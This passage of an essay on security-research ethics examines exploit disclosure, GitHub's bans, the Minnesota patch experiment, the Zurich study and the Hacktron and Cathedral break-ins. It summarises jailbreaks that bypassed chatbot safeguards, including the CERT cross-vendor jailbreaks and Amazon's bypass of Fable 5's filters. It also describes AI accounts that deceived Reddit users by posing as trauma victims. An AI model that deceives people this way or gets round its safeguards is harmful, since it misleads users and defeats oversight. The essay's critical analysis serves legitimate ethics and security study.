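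The policy also limits what GitHub should do to the researcher. GitHub should restrict the particular file, preferably by requiring a login to view it, and remove it only as a last resort. GitHub says it will contact the owner where possible, keep the restriction temporary where feasible and hear appeals.

The 2026 ban is hard to reconcile with these rules. Attackers used three of the tools, but Cyber Security News describes intruders who got in with stolen passwords and then ran renamed copies, which suggests they brought the files with them, although they could have downloaded them from GitHub earlier. If GitHub removed the account because of widespread abuse, it acted late, more than six weeks after the first confirmed attack and two days after Microsoft had fixed the last of the three flaws that attackers were known to be using. The other three flaws still had no fix, but the policy does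 not list that as a ground for removal.

GitHub also removed an entire account, although the policy refers to a "specific instance of the content". It gave no public reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. The researcher complained that Microsoft had wiped the account "just like that", which suggests he got no useful warning. It is unclear whether he appealed.

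GitHub could still have had a defensible reason for the ban. Its policy is to assume good intentions, and that is hard to do with someone who openly wants to hurt a company and accepts that its customers will suffer. GitHub may also have relied on a different rule, such as one about threats. The "bones" remark came after the ban, so it cannot have been the reason, but his earlier posts were hostile too. If GitHub did have such a reason, stating it would have made the ban much easier to defend.

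Later events make the decision look even less consistent. The researcher returned to GitHub on June 9 under the name MSNightmare and posted an exploit of the same kind. In July, he still had a GitHub page for LegacyHive, according to LevelBlue's *LegacyHive* (2026). GitHub should have removed the new exploit if the May ban was for the content, or the new account if the ban was for the person. It may have relented after the criticism, or it may simply have wanted to avoid another dispute.

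People with no part in the dispute have also lost access to GitHub or to readers there. In *surviving GITHUB, MICROSOFT, and ANATEL repression without a cent* (2026), a Brazilian user called Extencil described how GitHub suspended the account on June 8, moments after Extencil copied a well-known collection of security techniques. GitHub's support staff told users who asked about such restrictions that it was investigating account hijacking and had acted "out of an abundance of caution". Extencil blamed a purge connected to Nightmare-Eclipse, but that is a guess. GitHub's explanation is at least as plausible, because intruders had recently stolen thousands of GitHub's internal repositories.

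GitHub hid the profile of Ubikron, an investigation tool, while its developer was adding a list of online resources. He and two other security researchers told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that they had received no warning.

### Can a company judge attacks on its own products?

In the Nightmare-Eclipse dispute, Microsoft wrote the flawed software, received the bug reports, owned the code host and threatened to involve the police. Naceri says it had also fired him. CSO Online and Burnel both attribute the GitHub ban to Microsoft, but neither shows who made the decision. GitHub's staff could have acted without consulting anyone at Microsoft, and the public would have no way to know.

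A company in this position has an incentive to remove evidence of its own mistakes, but it also has some of the best information. Microsoft can see which customers are under attack and knows when a fix will be ready, while an outside moderator would have to rely on news reports. Microsoft also has a real interest in protecting its customers, and its interests match theirs as long as an exploit works and no fix exists.

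GitLab's decision is the best evidence that GitHub's ban was not simply retaliation. GitLab competes with GitHub and gains nothing by protecting Windows, yet it suspended the replacement account within days for hosting working zero-day exploits, according to Notebookcheck. A neutral host might therefore have banned the researcher too. But GitLab acted just after GitHub's ban had made the account notorious, and it never promised to follow GitHub's policy.

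A company can sometimes respond fairly to an attack on its own systems. In March 2012, a user called homakov exploited a flaw in GitHub two days after privately reporting a different one. GitHub suspended him while it investigated, then reinstated him after finding no malicious intent. *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), published the same day, explains the decision. GitHub could check its own records to see what he had done, and the harm was small. It would have found it much harder to be lenient with someone who had given attackers a working tool.

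The same conflict could easily arise in AI. X moderates posts on its platform and also offers Grok, so it would be judging a researcher who posted an attack on its own chatbot there. Microsoft sells AI assistants and owns GitHub, where researchers commonly post proofs of concept against such products.

For exploits of Microsoft products, GitHub could ask an outside body such as CERT/CC to decide whether a removal should stand, with Microsoft supplying the evidence. A review might take days, which is too slow when an attack is spreading. GitHub could put the file behind a login immediately and let the reviewers decide whether to restore it, which would fit its existing preference for temporary restrictions. It could also publish the rule and evidence behind each decision, so outsiders could compare how it treats exploits for Microsoft's products with how it treats those for Google's or Apple's.

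### What removal achieves once copies exist

GitHub removed the Windows exploits too late to contain them. The ban came 51 days after the first release. Nightmare-Eclipse (2026) already had 456 forks (copies in other users' accounts) of BlueHammer, 64 of RedSun and 18 of UnDefend on a copy of his GitHub page that lists only the first three tools. People can also download code without forking it. When the researcher returned in June, he wrote, "Once it's public, you can't remove it". Tom's Hardware had already made the same argument against the ban.

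For BlueHammer, this is almost certainly right. For MiniPlasma it is less clear, because the exploit was only about ten days old when GitHub acted and the flaw had no fix. A removal breaks the links in news articles and makes the code harder to find by searching. A determined attacker will find another copy, but a less skilled or less patient one may give up. Even a few days' delay could help if a fix is about to arrive. Removal also hinders defenders, who use the same code to check whether their systems are vulnerable and whether a fix works.

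Removing a single file soon after its release is therefore easier to justify than closing an account weeks later. The account ban did not stop the researcher from publishing. He moved to GitLab, then to his own blog, and then back to GitHub. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reports that he released another Windows exploit in November, almost six months after the bans.

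Removal can work much better when the danger depends on where people find the material. PoisonGPT could mislead developers because it was on Hugging Face, a trusted site, under a name that looked like EleutherAI's. After Hugging Face disabled the page, any private copies still gave false information about the Moon, but developers browsing the site could no longer mistake the model for the original. GPT-4chan could produce hateful posts wherever it ran, so removing it from Hugging Face did little about the copies people already had. The removal did stop Hugging Face from distributing the model, which a company can reasonably want even when it cannot prevent the harm.

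## When does a demonstration itself do harm?

A code host can only judge what a researcher has already published, but a live demonstration can do harm before then because it affects whoever is using the system or community under attack. Two university teams ran into this problem when they experimented on online communities without asking. In 2026, two security companies took a similar risk by breaking into the internal systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

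### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainers, the developers responsible for each part of the code. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a vulnerability past the maintainers this way. They used invented names to send small patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", that appeared to fix a minor bug but would also create the conditions for a more serious one.

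When a maintainer approved a patch by email, the researchers planned to point out the flaw and supply a correct version, so that the bad code would never reach users. None of the flawed patches entered the kernel. One patch they sent under a false name did, but the kernel's developers later found that it was correct and that the researchers had been wrong to think it flawed.

The experiment was too small to measure how well the maintainers review patches. The paper describes three flawed patches. If maintainers approved only 37% of such patches, they would still approve all three about one time in twenty, so even three approvals would have left the true rate very uncertain. The experiment could show at most that the attack is possible. The paper also examined old patches that had introduced bugs by accident, and this analysis took up none of the maintainers' time.

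Wu and Lu did not think they were doing research on people, so they applied to the university's ethics board only afterward. The board exempted the study, saying it examined a process rather than individuals. They said they wanted to make that process safer. They had kept each patch under five lines to save the maintainers' time, and they apologized for the time they had taken. They also said they could not have asked for permission, because that would have alerted the maintainers.

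The sanction came eight months later, in April 2021, after another Minnesota student sent the kernel some poor patches from an experimental bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, mistook them for a new round of the experiment. He announced that he would reject all future contributions from the university and proposed removing 190 earlier ones. The heads of the computer science department suspended the research the same day and promised an investigation. *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study* (Meissner, 2021) reproduces their statement.

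The researchers apologized within days and withdrew their paper from IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted it. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, then organized a review of 435 contributions from the university. The reviewers found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Most of the rest no longer mattered or already had a fix. The board concluded that the patches outside the experiment were sent in good faith and asked the university to have an experienced developer check future patches before submission. The kernel's guidelines now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on their behavior.

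### AI accounts on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there without disclosing that a machine had written them. The comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

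The researchers compared three kinds of AI comments. Some responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, which a second AI model guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of ordinary users.

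Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers also falsely told the model, in its instructions for guessing personal traits, that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

Unlike the Minnesota team, the Zurich researchers consulted an ethics commission before their study began. According to the university, the commission called the study exceptionally challenging and recommended that the researchers justify their method better, give participants as much information as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators said the team later switched to personalized arguments without consulting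 the commission again.

The researchers argued that anyone with bad intentions could already do the same thing at much larger scale, so society needed to know how well it worked. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that telling users would have made the study unworkable. After the experiment, they told the moderators what they had done but asked to remain anonymous.

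Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, where people might no longer believe that they were arguing with a person. The researchers' university considered the risks minimal. It's hard to say how much any one user suffered, but someone who describes a personal belief to an AI posing as a rape survivor has reason to feel tricked. The experiment also damaged the trust of members who never read an AI comment.

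Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company would send the university formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication, but the university said this was outside its powers and "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". After the public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university said its commission would review such studies more strictly.

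### Two break-ins at AI companies

Hacktron, a company that sells AI-assisted security testing, began looking for a way into OpenAI's help forum on July 23, 2026. The forum runs on Discourse, a popular discussion program, and Discourse's makers host it. Hacktron's researchers had Claude search their own copy of the software and found a flaw in how it handled images. By early on July 25, they had used the flaw to take control of the real forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, then let them take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the company's private code.

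*Hacking OpenAI* (2026) is by the researchers who carried out the hack, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. They say they wanted to prove their access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". They used an employee's Codex account to open a harmless pull request (a proposal to change code) in OpenAI's main internal repository. OpenAI could find the request in its own records, so the researchers did not have to copy any code as evidence.

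The order of events is less favorable to Hacktron. The researchers had reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty several hours before they opened the pull request. They could have waited for a reply or asked for permission to continue. Instead, they went ahead, added the proof to their report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. They had a practical reason to continue, because companies often pay less for a flaw if nobody has demonstrated its consequences. But they took over several employees' accounts when one would probably have been enough.

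OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and warned other users of its software. On September 1, OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and said its program had "explicitly excluded" testing of the forum. OpenAI said the payment was for finding the flaw on its side, "not the actions against Discourse".

OpenAI thus paid for the result while disowning part of the method. On November 6, it went further by announcing a collaboration with Hacktron to test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* reported. This was a sensible use of Hacktron's skills, but other researchers could learn the wrong lesson from it, since a team that broke the same rule and found nothing would have had no discovery to offset its offense.

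Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic led to a much more hostile dispute. The startup was months old, and its founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office once associated with Elon Musk. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reported that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' business software and reached sales, personnel and IT systems. According to Cathedral's draft report, the exposed material included salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

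Anthropic confirmed the access but described it as limited. The systems held some customers' business contacts and basic account records, but Cathedral did not reach conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitors had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. If so, the twelve-hour figure may leave out those failed attempts.

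More seriously, Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the program's rules, had not truthfully disclosed everything it did and had exaggerated the danger to national security, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

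Stamos's view supports the value of the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral behaved properly. In its reported statements, Anthropic does not identify which rule Cathedral broke or what activity it concealed. Anthropic could strengthen its case considerably by publishing a record of what the agents did and comparing it with Cathedral's report.

Cathedral's claim of minimal access also needs more support. A tester can usually prove access to a salary database by recording its column headings and the number of rows, without opening anyone's entry. This takes extra care with AI agents, because an agent may open dozens of files while deciding what to do next, and its logs may contain copies. Even if Cathedral kept its staff from reading the material, it could still have collected more than it needed.

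Both companies had a commercial reason to make their findings sound dramatic. Hacktron sells security testing, and Cathedral had raised $160 million and was working for at least three federal agencies. Despite the accusations against Cathedral, OpenAI announced on November 2, a week after the dispute became public, that Cathedral's researchers would help test OpenAI's defenses.

### Eight tests for a live demonstration

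The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical and behavioral research to computing. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good while keeping harm low), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Under the report, researchers should also consider everyone their work could harm, whether or not those people count as research subjects. By that standard, the Minnesota board's reason for exempting the Linux study was irrelevant, because the experiment took up the maintainers' time regardless of what it was officially studying.

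USENIX Security now requires every submission to discuss ethics. Under its guidelines, authors should identify who could be affected and weigh the harms, paying particular attention to deception and experiments on live systems. An ethics board's approval is not enough to make a study acceptable under these guidelines. IEEE S&P set up a research ethics committee after the dispute over the Linux paper.

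Eight practical tests follow from these principles. The first two are permission from whoever runs the system and consent from the people affected. A tester can easily have one without the other. OpenAI can invite attacks on its own servers but can't consent for Discourse, and Anthropic's program can't authorize a break-in at one of its suppliers. Permission isn't the only legal consideration either, since the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research also depends on how carefully the tester avoids harm.

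The third test is deception. The Menlo Report draws on US rules for research on people, under which an ethics board can waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also explain the study to participants afterward. These conditions allow some secret experiments, but researchers must justify each part of the secrecy.

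The next four tests come from beneficence: how much the demonstration burdens other people, what data it touches, whether the researcher can undo its effects, and whether a test copy would have served. The burden test also draws on justice. Linux maintainers review patches for everyone who uses the kernel, and many do so unpaid, so it's unfair to treat their time as a free resource for research. The last test is whether the researcher reports everything, because the owner needs a complete account to repair the damage. The Menlo Report also treats openness about methods and results as part of a researcher's duty to the public.

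| Test | Minnesota | Zurich | Hacktron | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | None; broke the forum's rule on AI comments | Bounty program existed but excluded the forum | Worked under Anthropic's program; compliance disputed |
| Consent of those affected | None from maintainers | None from forum members | None from Discourse or the employees | No sign of consent from employees or suppliers |
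| Deception | False names and hidden flaws | Invented people with invented traumas | Acted through employees' accounts | None reported during the test; Anthropic alleges incomplete disclosure later |
| Burden on others | Review of bad patches, then a large audit | Moderators' time, members' trust | Urgent repairs over a weekend | Investigation, business software temporarily disabled |
| Data touched | Nothing private | Posting histories, used to guess personal traits | Employee accounts; says it read nothing sensitive | Salaries, transcripts, messages, some customer contacts |
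| Reversibility | Good for the code, poor for lost time | Poor | Good, if the account is accurate | Partial; nobody can undo the exposure |
| Would a test copy have served? | Partly, with volunteer reviewers | Partly, with recruited participants | For the forum flaw, yes; for OpenAI's login flaw, no | Probably not, because the weakness lay in Anthropic's own setup |
| Full reporting | Paper published, but false names disclosed late | Told moderators afterward; withheld own names | Same-day reports, later a public timeline | Reported; completeness disputed |

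Hacktron does best on these tests, although it ignored the limits of OpenAI's program. It touched little data, reported within hours and left a proof that OpenAI could delete. The Zurich study does worst, mainly because it invented traumas and used people's posting histories. The Minnesota researchers deceived fewer people and took more care to prevent lasting damage, but they imposed on people who had no reason to expect it. Judging Cathedral requires better evidence about its logs and the program's rules.

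The seriousness of each failure matters as well as the number. An ordinary jailbreak in the tester's own account may fail the permission test, because the leading companies forbid it, yet pass almost every other test. Nobody else uses that conversation, and the tester sees no stranger's data. The company can still object to the rule-breaking, but it can't reasonably treat the jailbreak like the Zurich experiment. A demonstration that exposes thousands of private records can be indefensible even when the company has invited it.

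### When asking first would spoil the test

Some weaknesses appear only under real conditions, and asking for permission can hide them. A maintainer who expects a flawed patch will read every patch more closely. A Reddit user who knows that a machine wrote a comment may dismiss it. Hacktron could study Discourse on its own computers, but the flaw in OpenAI's login system existed only at OpenAI. People make the same argument about researchers who hide instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers using AI.

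The Minnesota researchers wanted to expose a real danger. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending about two years earning the trust of the project's volunteer maintainer. A realistic test of such a project would have to imitate some of the same deceit.

One option is to ask a few leaders for permission and not tell anyone else. Companies routinely do this when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. Suppose 3 of 100 Linux maintainers knew about the test, and the researchers sent ten patches to maintainers chosen at random. On average, only 0.3 of the patches would reach someone who knew, and that person could hand the patch to a colleague. The informed maintainers could also stop any flawed patch that passed review, which is safer than relying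 on the researchers to email a warning in time.

Leaders cannot fully consent for everyone else, though. An employer can include security tests in the conditions of a job, but Kroah-Hartman does not employ most of the people who review patches. The moderators of r/changemyview are volunteers, and the subreddit's members never authorized them to approve psychological experiments. A leader's consent is still much better than none, because it involves someone who knows the community, can refuse the worst ideas and has to answer to the members later.

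Researchers could also ask a whole community for general consent. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article borrowed this idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that the public can approve a type of secret without knowing the details. Forum members might agree to let researchers post some undisclosed AI comments during the next year, within stated limits. Members would be slightly more suspicious, which would weaken the result somewhat, but they wouldn't know which comments to suspect. Those who objected could stay out or leave.

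The same reader suspected that the members would have refused, and added that "they will say no" is never an acceptable reason for not asking. That seems right when the members are the subjects of the experiment. It's less convincing when a powerful company refuses a test to hide a danger to its customers. A researcher who tests the company's product with their own account and data puts nobody else at risk, so the company's refusal deserves less weight.

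The usual remedy in psychology is a debriefing, in which the researcher explains the deception, answers questions and lets participants withdraw their data. In the Linux study, a prompt message to each maintainer could have done most of this, but it could not have returned the maintainers' time. Debriefing works less well on a public forum, where some people delete their accounts or never read the message and others have already repeated an argument they found persuasive. It also causes some of the harm, because many members lose trust only when they learn about the experiment. That is a reason to think hard before starting, since keeping the experiment secret forever would be worse.

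Sometimes a less realistic study answers most of the question. As the forum's moderators pointed out, OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview data. This can show whether a model writes a stronger argument than people do, but not whether a real poster would give up a belief, so the Zurich team would have learned less by following OpenAI's example. A study in which recruited volunteers state their real opinions and then argue with an unidentified partner would come closer to testing that.

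Even if the Zurich experiment had to be secret, the researchers did not need to use so much deception. They could have left out the personal profiles and told the model never to invent a biography. They could have tested whether AI arguments persuade people without having the model pose as a rape survivor. The US conditions for waiving consent are useful here because a researcher has to justify each deception separately and cannot excuse them all by pointing to the importance of the subject.

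The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for attacking a company that has a bug bounty. The program gives researchers permission in advance, but the company's defenders still don't know when an attack will come. Anthropic's monitors did not know when Cathedral would attack, so the test also showed how quickly they would notice an intruder. A researcher who wants to go beyond the program can usually ask its operators without alerting the rest of the staff. Hacktron had already told OpenAI about the flaw when it opened the pull request, so it had already given up any surprise.

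### Is it fair to ban a whole university?

Kroah-Hartman's ban covered everyone at the University of Minnesota, although only a small group had run the experiment. He had some good reasons to act quickly. The researchers had used false names, so he could not easily tell who else was involved. The university's ethics board had exempted the study, so it was more than the private misconduct of two people. The maintainers also had no duty to spend time investigating a stranger's employer, and they were free to stop accepting its patches, as they are with any other contributor.

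The ban also put pressure on the university. Critics had publicly attacked the experiment in late 2020, but the department's leaders wrote in April that they had "learned today about the details". They suspended the research within hours. A ban on Lu and Wu alone might not have had the same effect, because the university would have lost much less.

However, the ban was a poor defense against flawed patches. The hypocrite commits came from Gmail addresses, so a rule against university addresses would not have stopped them. It affected only people who disclosed where they worked, and a dishonest researcher could have opened another free account.

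The plan to remove earlier contributions could have made Linux less safe. About 80% of the 435 patches that developers reviewed were correct, and removing a correct fix can bring the old bug back. To avoid this, the developers had to examine the patches one by one. Much of that work resulted from their own sweeping response rather than the experiment, but they would have had no reason to do it if the researchers had not deceived them.

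The people who had done nothing wrong have the strongest complaint about the ban. The student whose patches set it off had used a poor tool, but the advisory board found no bad faith in that work. Other students and staff at the university may never have heard of the study. Punishing them can encourage colleagues to watch one another, but a student in another laboratory cannot realistically supervise a professor's experiments. A company, however, directs its employees' work. If Anthropic excluded Cathedral from its program, it would be penalizing the organization that had planned the test.

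The moderators of r/changemyview responded more narrowly. They identified the accounts, complained to the university and asked it to stop publication, but did not ban everyone in Zurich. This spared innocent people but left the moderators dependent on the university, which issued a warning and declined their main request. Public criticism probably did more than the formal complaint to stop the paper.

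A temporary pause is easier to defend than an indefinite ban. Maintainers who discover a deceptive experiment could immediately stop accepting patches from the research group and give the university two weeks to name everyone involved. If it refused, they could extend the pause to the whole university but still accept patches that an established developer had checked. The Linux developers ended up with a similar arrangement, since the advisory board gave the university a way to regain their trust. If they had announced those conditions along with the ban, innocent contributors would have known what they had to do to return.

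## Does publishing the details of an attack help attackers more than defenders?

A researcher who has tested an attack without harming anyone still has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing the details warns customers, pressures the vendor and lets other researchers check the claim, but it may also save criminals weeks of work.

The case for openness dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured its design. Hall and colleagues apply this principle to modern software and warn that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security. However, they also report that security researchers generally prefer to disclose an attack in stages.

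Microsoft argued during its dispute with Nightmare-Eclipse that private reporting lets it update its products before exploit code reaches "the hands of bad actors", and it called uncoordinated releases of such code "never justifiable". Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told Security Boulevard that Microsoft was defending only what researchers owe vendors. Vendors owe prompt and complete fixes in return, he argued, and a flaw from 2020 still gave full control of an up-to-date Windows computer.

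### Four factors that decide the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. The factors that matter most here are whether a fix exists, how fast it reaches users, how easily attackers could discover the flaw themselves, and how much detail the researcher releases.

Suppose 10,000 shops use a payment program with a serious flaw. If a researcher publishes everything on day 0, thieves start using the attack on day 5 and the vendor releases a rushed fix on day 20. If the researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor takes longer to fix it, and the details come out on the day of the fix. Thieves again need five days to use them, unless they have already found the flaw. In both cases, shops install the fix at a steady rate over 30 days. The table counts "shop-days",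 each of which is one day that one shop is unpatched while thieves have the attack.

| Thieves would find the flaw themselves on | Vendor's fix after a private report | Shop-days if published at once | Shop-days if reported privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Day 45 | 300,000 | 104,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 45 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 120 | 300,000 | 750,000 |

Private reporting is much safer when the vendor is fairly quick and the thieves are slow, but worse if thieves would soon find the flaw anyway or the vendor does nothing for months. The amount of detail matters too. If the researcher published at once without the working code, and thieves needed until day 15 to write their own, the total would fall from 300,000 to 200,000.

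The example understates one risk of immediate publication because it treats all thieves as a single group. A gang that finds a flaw may keep it secret from the others, but a public post reveals it to every gang at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication helps some attackers much more than others. The most capable would have found the flaw themselves, and the least capable cannot use a technical description. Attackers in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", benefit most. Ready-made code extends that zone to people with very little skill. The two also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

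### What happened after publication in software security

Vendors seem to patch a flaw faster once it is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tracked how long vendors took to fix flaws, some of which became public before a patch existed. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

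The raw data suggest the opposite. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the flaws, which date from 2001 to 2003, and found that the public ones stayed unpatched longer. This is probably because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, so a fair comparison has to adjust for severity. After adjusting, the blog estimated that private reports delayed a patch by 35%, or 63% in a revised model, with a much smaller effect for severe flaws. However, both models fit the data poorly, and the blog appears to have interpreted its main result backward, since a positive coefficient in this type of model normally means that the patch came sooner. The original study is better evidence, although software companies now release updates very differently.

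A faster patch protects only the customers who install it. Kenna Security, a company that helps businesses manage vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed 473 exploited flaws. Attackers gained an average head start of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. A larger study of nearly 500 organizations put the gain at 98 days. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* also reports that early exploit code did not lead customers to fix their systems sooner, so publication may speed up the vendor's patch without speeding up its installation.

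The same study found nearly 15 times as much exploitation when a flaw had public exploit code as when it didn't. Publication probably did not cause all of that difference, because flaws in popular products attract both criminals and people who write exploits. Public code could also increase the measured difference by helping antivirus companies recognize attacks they would otherwise miss. But antivirus companies took longer to produce detection signatures when exploit code preceded the patch, so better detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

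Customers take much longer to install fixes for some products than for others. Organizations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days but took more than 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. A 90-day deadline would give most users of Google and Microsoft products time to update, but few users of Linux and SAP software.

The Windows exploits that led to Nightmare-Eclipse's bans link publication to crime more directly. Huntress dates BlueHammer's release to April 2, 2026, and found an intruder trying to use a build of the public code on April 10, four days before Microsoft's fix. On April 16, Huntress also saw RedSun and UnDefend in use. Nightmare-Eclipse had published both that day, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026).

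None of the three tools appears to have worked during the break-in. Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, blocked BlueHammer under a name that abbreviates the tool's own, so Microsoft had evidently updated Defender to detect the code before it had a patch. The intruder made several blunders and seemed unfamiliar with UnDefend, which suggests someone who could download an exploit but not write one. But Huntress may be more likely to catch clumsy intruders than skilled ones, so this failure is only mildly reassuring.

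Other people may have found the BlueHammer flaw independently. Microsoft credited two other researchers, Zen Dodd and Yuanpei Xu, with reporting it, but the credit does not show when they found it.

Attackers often don't wait for official notice of a flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, the evidence was dated on or before the day the flaw was added to CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Some of those attackers had found the flaws themselves, but others could have used exploit code that a researcher had already posted.

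AI tools should make it easier to rediscover flaws, but attacks have not yet risen to match. New entries in the CVE catalog rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, which is close to the rate for all flaws. These figures may rise as attackers catch up. They also leave out flaws that criminals found with AI and kept to themselves, which would be the most worrying kind.

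### Why attacks on AI models are harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics responded with arguments from software security, such as that researchers need access to a dangerous tool to defend against it. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show how little the delay would achieve.

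Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed these arguments too readily. A vendor can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. In one example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that would be burdensome. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

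Their conclusion applies only partly to jailbreaks and prompt injection. They were mainly discussing research that creates a new capability, whereas someone who attacks a chatbot exposes a weakness that its developer can try to repair. Five years later, Hall and colleagues were more hopeful about openness. They argued that the AI field can learn from how security researchers invite outside scrutiny and share what they find, but acknowledged that AI raises problems that ordinary software does not.

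A developer cannot usually trace a jailbreak to a faulty line of code. It can train the model to refuse the request, or add a filter for similar ones, but a reworded version may still get through. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

AI companies that run models on their own servers have an advantage over most software vendors, because every user gets a new filter as soon as the company installs it. In the shop example, this would remove the 30 days of gradual installation. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage because they cannot force users to replace copies they have already downloaded.

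A single jailbreak may also work on many companies' models. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes one that affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and another that affected seven. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. A public fix by one company could therefore have prompted attackers to try the same jailbreak on the others.

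The center notified five of the seven companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first five 50 days to respond but X only 17. The center wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but its records contain a statement from only one of the seven companies. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown".

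Only DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replied. It called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" instead of an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said the model had made up the supposed internal information in the example. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its protections. Its status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", even though the center named it among the affected services.

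This disagreement matters because disclosure rules usually assume that both sides agree a vulnerability exists. Even if DeepSeek is right, users and rival companies benefit from learning that the same trick works almost everywhere. The center rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that their wide reach made misuse more likely.

### The Fable 5 dispute

A private report about a single model had much larger consequences in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Amazon's researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws despite the filters.

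Amazon took its report to the Trump administration on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials. The next afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

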